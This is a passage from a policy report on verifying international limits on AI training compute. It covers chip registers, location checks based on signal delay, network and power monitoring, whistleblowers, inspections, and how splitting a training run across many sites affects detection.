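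Their draft offers some protection for the most sensitive material. Inspectors may examine training data and code only under supervision, either on site or through an approved secure system. The operator logs their access, and they may not take storage devices away. Military and intelligence sites could have more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors. These provisions protect a run's contents better than its size and location, which a ledger has to record.

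Seferis and Fist suggest that cloud providers report customers by identifier instead of legal name. For the totals to work, every provider would have to use the same identifier for the same customer, so somebody must hold the list that connects identifiers to names. People in the industry could probably still guess which company was behind an entry for one of the largest runs, because only a few could supply 100,000 H100s.

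Separating the tasks may limit the damage better. An official applying a threshold needs only run identifiers and compute totals, while an inspector checking an owner's account needs the owner's chip-hours but not its customers' names. The two sets of records could share random entry numbers, and a small group of inspectors could open a sample of matching entries to confirm that they describe the same hours. Other states would see only whether a run had crossed a threshold.

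This would not remove the need for trust, because the small group would still see both sides of the entries it sampled. It would also slow the search for an assignment of runs to sites, which needs the complete records. Seferis and Fist think cloud providers already collect most of the necessary data. They think the main obstacle is political, since the United States, the EU and China would have to agree on one body to receive it. A ledger covering only one of them would still prevent double counting there, but companies A, B and C could avoid the threshold by choosing partners abroad.

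## How could verifiers find sites that were never declared?

Reconciliation starts from a list of declared chips, so it misses undeclared ones. A model trained at a secret site still passes the summed test if the declared chips had enough capacity to train it. If the developer never releases the model, the verifier has nothing to test.

A failed test can show that chips are missing, but not where they are. Chips may also be missing when the test passes, even if the verifier has added everything correctly.

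Even a small gap in the declarations would matter. If the world has about 41 million H100-equivalents, a register that covered 99.9% of them would miss 41,000, which could supply 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. Rahman concludes that developers could train models above every existing or proposed compute threshold on clusters too small to fall under any proposed monitoring rule. Verifiers therefore need evidence that doesn't come from the declarations.

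### Six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the verifier's work into separate tasks: confirming that the declared work is what the developer claims and follows the rules, that the declared chips did no other large job, and that nobody has a large undeclared cluster. Chips in many places count as one cluster if a single entity controls them.

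Good detection on declared chips can't make up for poor detection on undeclared ones. If a verifier would catch 90% of secret runs on declared chips but only 20% of those on undeclared chips, a violator who knows this will use undeclared chips and face a 20% chance of being caught. A run could also use both kinds, so Baker and colleagues suggest setting the limit for each kind at half the overall limit.

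They then group the available methods into six layers. Each layer should be able to cover every task by itself, so that the system still works if one fails.

| Layer | What it observes | How it deals with undeclared chips |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Signed records of what each chip ran | Chips refuse to run forbidden work |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Chip tracking, or servers that lock themselves |
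| Analog sensors | Power use, heat and similar signals | Chip tracking, or servers that lock themselves |
| Whistleblower programmes | What staff choose to report | Staff report the site |
| Interviews | What staff reveal under questioning | Inconsistent answers point to the site |
| National intelligence | Intercepted messages, human sources and hacked systems | Agencies look for the site directly |

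As the third column shows, the second and third layers need another method to deal with hidden sites, because a tap or a power meter observes only the equipment it is attached to. Baker and colleagues expect that violators could get around the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. The three layers that rely on people could start much sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work.

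### Tracking chips from manufacture to disposal

Chip tracking starts at the factory, where each chip gets an identity and an entry in a register. The register then records every sale and move until someone destroys the chip. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could begin immediately with site visits and cameras that show whether any chips leave.

A rule about where chips may be kept would make the register more useful. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes a hypothetical agreement that allows data-centre chips only in factories, data centres, storage, disposal facilities and time-limited transit between them. An inspector who found many such chips anywhere else would have found a violation, without having to work out what the chips had computed. This would help with multi-site runs, because the chips at one small site may reveal little about the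 size of the whole run.

Inspectors can detect missing chips by checking a random sample of the registered ones. Suppose owners have registered 2 million chips and secretly moved 10,000 of them, or 0.5%, to undeclared sites. If inspectors choose 600 serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips, they have a 95% chance of choosing at least one that is missing (1 − 0.995⁶⁰⁰). The chance is the same whether the missing chips went to one site or 50. Splitting a run across sites therefore gives no protection against this check, and because multi-site runs are less efficient, owners would have to move more chips.

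But inspectors can sample only chips that are in the register. No complete international register exists, and millions of chips would already be in use when a new one began. MIRI expects the parties to its draft agreement to find a very large percentage of these at the start. That is plausible for chips in big data centres, but chips that have passed through several resellers would be harder to find. Even a very large percentage may not be enough, as the 99.9% example shows.

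Registering new chips is easier because few factories make them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 proposed mechanisms by how close they are to use and puts chip registries in the "near-term" group, which needs engineering but no fundamental research. In 2023, fewer than two dozen facilities worldwide could make advanced chips. Analysts can already use customs data to look for smuggling routes, but these data show suspicious flows of goods, not the address of a hidden site.

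### Location checks based on signal delay

Location checks work because no signal travels faster than light. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. In optical fibre, a signal covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,000 kilometres away by fibre, or 1,500 kilometres at the speed of light in a vacuum. Repeating the check from several servers narrows the area where the chip could be.

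A slow network can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but nothing can make it seem closer as long as its key stays secret. Scher and Thiergart consider protecting that key the main security problem, because anyone who extracted it could answer from a machine elsewhere.

This method can usually show which country or region a chip is in, but it can't distinguish a declared building from an undeclared one across the street or show what the chip is doing. It is more useful with a register, because the verifier can then follow up on chips that respond from the wrong region or stop responding. Rahman argues that authorities would notice if many chips stopped responding at once.

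*The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports a demonstration of the technology on NVIDIA's H100s, and Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in AI chips must use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software uses signal delay as one of its checks and covers more than 100,000 chips (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*). Those chips probably make up around 1% of the world's AI computing capacity, or less.

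The purpose of tracking chips so far is to enforce American export controls. *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also assesses it for that use. The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require some way to verify where exported chips are. In July 2026, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that senators planned to attach it to the annual defence bill. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, expected the final text in December.

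The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But NVIDIA, one of its members, privately told Representative Bill Foster that it could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). NVIDIA has not confirmed Foster's account, although its software now does similar tracking.

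Even if the bill becomes law, it would do little to reveal undeclared sites in general. The version Rehman examined covers chips that companies export or transfer abroad, so it leaves out chips that stay in the United States. The Commerce Department could also accept inspections or other measures instead of signal checks.

### Restricting fast links to approved chips

Another proposal would build a limit into the chips. Each chip could exchange data at full speed only with an approved set of partners, and much more slowly with all others. Owners could then run small groups of chips normally but couldn't combine them into an unapproved cluster.

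No chip works this way today, and Ansari rates the idea as speculative. Ansari also describes a proposal to limit traffic outside the approved set to 1 gigabyte per second, or 8 Gbit/s. This limit would stop ordinary data-parallel training between sites, but Streaming DiLoCo could stay within it.

Rahman writes that restricting links to approved chips would directly block the communication DiLoCo depends on. That would require a far lower limit, which might also disrupt ordinary work such as scientific simulations. Ansari found no published analysis of what limit would stop frontier training while still permitting that work.

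A limit of this kind prevents clusters from forming but doesn't help anyone find them. It also can't change chips already bought. At declared sites, however, verifiers could restrict the cables leaving a group of existing chips, as Scher and Thiergart propose.

### Network records at declared sites

A declared site's network traffic records could lead verifiers to an undeclared site working on the same training run. The two sites would have to exchange updates, and the records would show how much data left the declared site and where it went first. Verifiers could compare this with the site's stated work. For instance, a site that only answers text questions should send out roughly as much data as its answers contain.

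Baker and colleagues describe taps that record a random sample of the data passing between racks, servers or individual chips. These would reveal much more about the computation, but the verifier could read the data only if it was unencrypted or the operator shared the key. The most thorough version would require companies to redesign the networking hardware around the chips. Simpler taps could be added to existing equipment but would capture less of the traffic.

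A run that used only undeclared sites would never appear in these records. Monitoring the public internet would help little, because most traffic is encrypted and low-communication training needs no more capacity than many ordinary customers use. Rahman rates its effectiveness very low against both states and other actors. Capping everyone's internet speed would work better against private groups, but Rahman rejects it because of the extreme burden on the public.

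### Checking that a declared site runs only its stated workload

Verifiers can also check whether declared chips are doing extra work. Baker and colleagues suggest measuring power use as well as rerunning a sample of the declared work. Secret work on the same chips would make the declared job unusually slow, use more power than that job needs, or produce an unexpected pattern of power use.

Automatic classifiers are available now, but only as a first screen. Ansari cites a system that identified AI training with 95% accuracy from measurements such as power use and network traffic. Suppose it misses 5% of secret training runs and wrongly flags 5% of other jobs. If a verifier applied it to 10,000 jobs, ten of which were secret training runs, it would catch nine or ten of them but also flag about 500 other jobs. Researchers haven't tested the system systematically against operators who try to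 deceive it, and accuracy falls when a run is spread over several cloud providers.

Chips that count their own operations would be more precise. Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to come into wide use. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a cruder solution for the meantime. If inspectors can't confirm that declared chips are free of forbidden work, the operator must switch them off, and inspectors must keep checking that they stay off.

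These checks make hidden sites harder to supply with chips, though they can't locate the sites. If a violator can't use spare capacity at declared sites, every chip in the secret run has to come from outside the register, which leaves more missing chips for verifiers to find through chip tracking.

### Power use and satellite images

Verifiers can use satellites and aircraft to look for undeclared data centres. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes searches with ordinary and infrared images, and measurements of electricity use. Inspectors at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitors nuclear programmes, already use satellite images to check what states tell them and to plan visits. States could make such searches more reliable by agreeing not to interfere with them, as they have in earlier arms-control treaties.

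Splitting a run across sites weakens this evidence more than it weakens any other kind. Twenty sites with 5,000 H100s each use at least as much electricity as one site with 100,000, but each one looks like many other buildings.

Power data alone also can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as weather simulations. Ansari found no published study that measures the false-alarm rate of searches based on power use. That rate matters a great deal because a search for small sites would have to cover thousands of ordinary buildings.

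Harack and colleagues conclude that a state can use satellite and power evidence to learn the broad shape of another state's investments in chips and power, but not what the chips compute. This evidence is therefore good for ruling out very large hidden sites and for choosing where to send inspectors, regardless of when the owner bought the chips.

### Whistleblowers and interviews

A large secret project needs people who know about it, and any of them might report it. Baker and colleagues suggest showing employees some of their employer's declarations, so that they can recognise false statements, and having them meet the verifier regularly in person. Rewards and anonymous reporting would give them more reason to speak up.

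If each person involved in a project independently has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 63% with 100 people and 99% with 500. If people feel less safe reporting and each person's chance is only 0.1%, these figures fall to about 10% and 39%.

The probabilities also aren't really independent, because a government that threatens families or controls who may travel can lower everyone's willingness to report at once. Rahman rates whistleblower programmes high against private actors but low against states, because a programme run by one country can't easily reach insiders in another.

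The United States already has a model in its financial regulator, which pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the resulting penalties. *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program to Stop Smuggling* (Fang, 2026) reports that the Senate unanimously passed a bill on 20 May 2026 to set up a similar programme for chip smuggling. The bill does not cover secret training, but Rahman proposes a parallel programme for unauthorised runs, which could apply to both old and new chips from its first day.

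Interviews could catch people who don't want to report anything, because a group may struggle to tell a consistent false story. Baker and colleagues note that better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable, but they don't recommend developing them, because governments could abuse them.

AI may reduce the number of people who could tell verifiers about an undeclared site. The papers on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Gemini listed 287, 529 and 1,254 contributors, but developers now leave much of the programming to AI. Work on buildings and hardware still needs people, and a training run spread across many sites involves more of this work than a run at one site.

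### Short-notice inspections

Inspectors can confirm a suspicion that other evidence has raised. Ansari considers physical inspections ready for use today, and they have a precedent. Rahman notes that the United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear facilities 18 times a year under a treaty that took effect in 2011.

Inspectors have to arrive with little warning, or the operator can move the evidence first. Rehman criticises the Chip Security Act on this point because it mentions only "periodic" audits. To find hidden sites, inspectors also need the right to enter undeclared buildings. If they could visit only declared data centres, they might find undeclared equipment there but would miss undeclared sites.

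Inspectors at a site that took part in a larger run might find records that lead to the other sites. With methods like Decoupled DiLoCo, training can continue after a site is lost, so closing one would not necessarily stop the run. Rahman therefore recommends coordinating inspections across a suspected network rather than visiting its sites one at a time.

### How well would these measures work against a state?

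Rahman rated six measures for use against states and against other actors. The last column, added here, shows whether each measure could apply to chips that people already own.

| Measure | Against non-state actors | Against states | Burden on others | Recommended by Rahman | Covers chips already sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes | Partly |
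| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low | Yes | Yes |
| Memory limit for unregistered clusters | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes | Yes |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes | Yes |
| Caps on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme | No | Yes |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No | Yes |

No measure is rated highly effective against a state. Rahman argues that the recommended measures, together with ordinary intelligence work, would restore the ability to monitor even hidden multi-site runs. For example, investigators could follow large purchases, which are hard for a private company to hide in a market economy.

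The ratings are judgements, though, not test results, and a state may be able to weaken several measures at once, for example by falsifying a register, intimidating employees and delaying inspectors. Baker and colleagues describe their six layers as largely independent, but this is least certain when the violator controls the territory.

Chips already sold are the main gap in the register. Verifiers can add location checks only to chips with suitable security features or firmware, which recent models such as the H100 have but many older ones don't. Replacing old chips would be expensive. At the prices Baker and colleagues use, 4 million H100s alone would cost $120 billion.

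If the world's stock of compute keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, chips made from now on will provide about 85% of it within two years. But the old chips would remain until their owners scrapped them, so measures built only into new chips would leave plenty of capacity for a secret training run.

### Does spreading a run make it easier to find?

MIRI argues that splitting a secret training run across many sites creates more evidence of it. The run needs more chips than it would at one site, and people have to obtain, install and maintain hardware at each location. Any purchase, building or technician could expose the run, so MIRI concludes that an evader would be highly unlikely to keep it secret.

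This argument is much stronger for very large runs than for small ones. MIRI's blog post describes a scenario in which technicians visit tens of thousands of sites. Rahman's later calculations suggest that a developer could cross the lower compute limits with far fewer sites. A project with only a few sites may need few people and leave little more evidence than a single data centre.

Having more sites also doesn't guarantee that inspectors are more likely to find one, because smaller sites can be hidden in more buildings. Suppose a country has 100 buildings that could each hold 100,000 H100s and 5,000 that could each hold 5,000, and inspectors visit 18 buildings a year at random.

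- If the run uses one large site, they have an 18% chance of finding it.
- If it uses 20 small sites, they have about a 7% chance of finding at least one.
- If a tip narrows the search to 200 buildings that include all 20 sites, the chance rises to about 86%.

In this example, splitting the run helps the violator when inspectors search at random but hurts when they have a good lead. There are 20 times as many sites to find, but 50 times as many buildings to search. MIRI's argument therefore depends more on informants, purchase records and chip tracking, which can supply leads, than on inspections or satellites. Baker and colleagues similarly consider inspections and satellite images less reliable against decentralised training, but think whistleblowing and chip tracking could still work.

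Ansari is more pessimistic, warning that frontier training runs could become harder to detect physically within a decade if distributed training continues to scale. Today, large, power-hungry sites make these runs visible. Kryś and colleagues accept that detection will become harder but argue that controls on chip supply, such as export controls, remain relevant.

Both views can be right, because dividing chips among many buildings makes each building less conspicuous without reducing the number of chips. Splitting a training run therefore makes searching for buildings much harder but has little effect on tracking chips from the factory.

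Chip supply may not remain easy to control, however. Ansari notes that registers and export controls work largely because so few companies can make advanced chips, and China is investing heavily in its own industry. A state that makes its own chips could keep some out of an international register from the start, unless inspectors had access to its factories. Ansari also cites an estimate that it would take between five and a half and eight years to develop and spread chips that measure their own work.

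Chip tracking would also fail if developers could train dangerous models on ordinary consumer devices. Baker and colleagues think this would undermine the technical layers, which focus on AI chips, and leave verifiers dependent on the many people who would have to take part. The largest open runs don't yet run on consumer devices. Participants in Covenant-72B used servers with at least eight high-end AI chips, which a register could cover.
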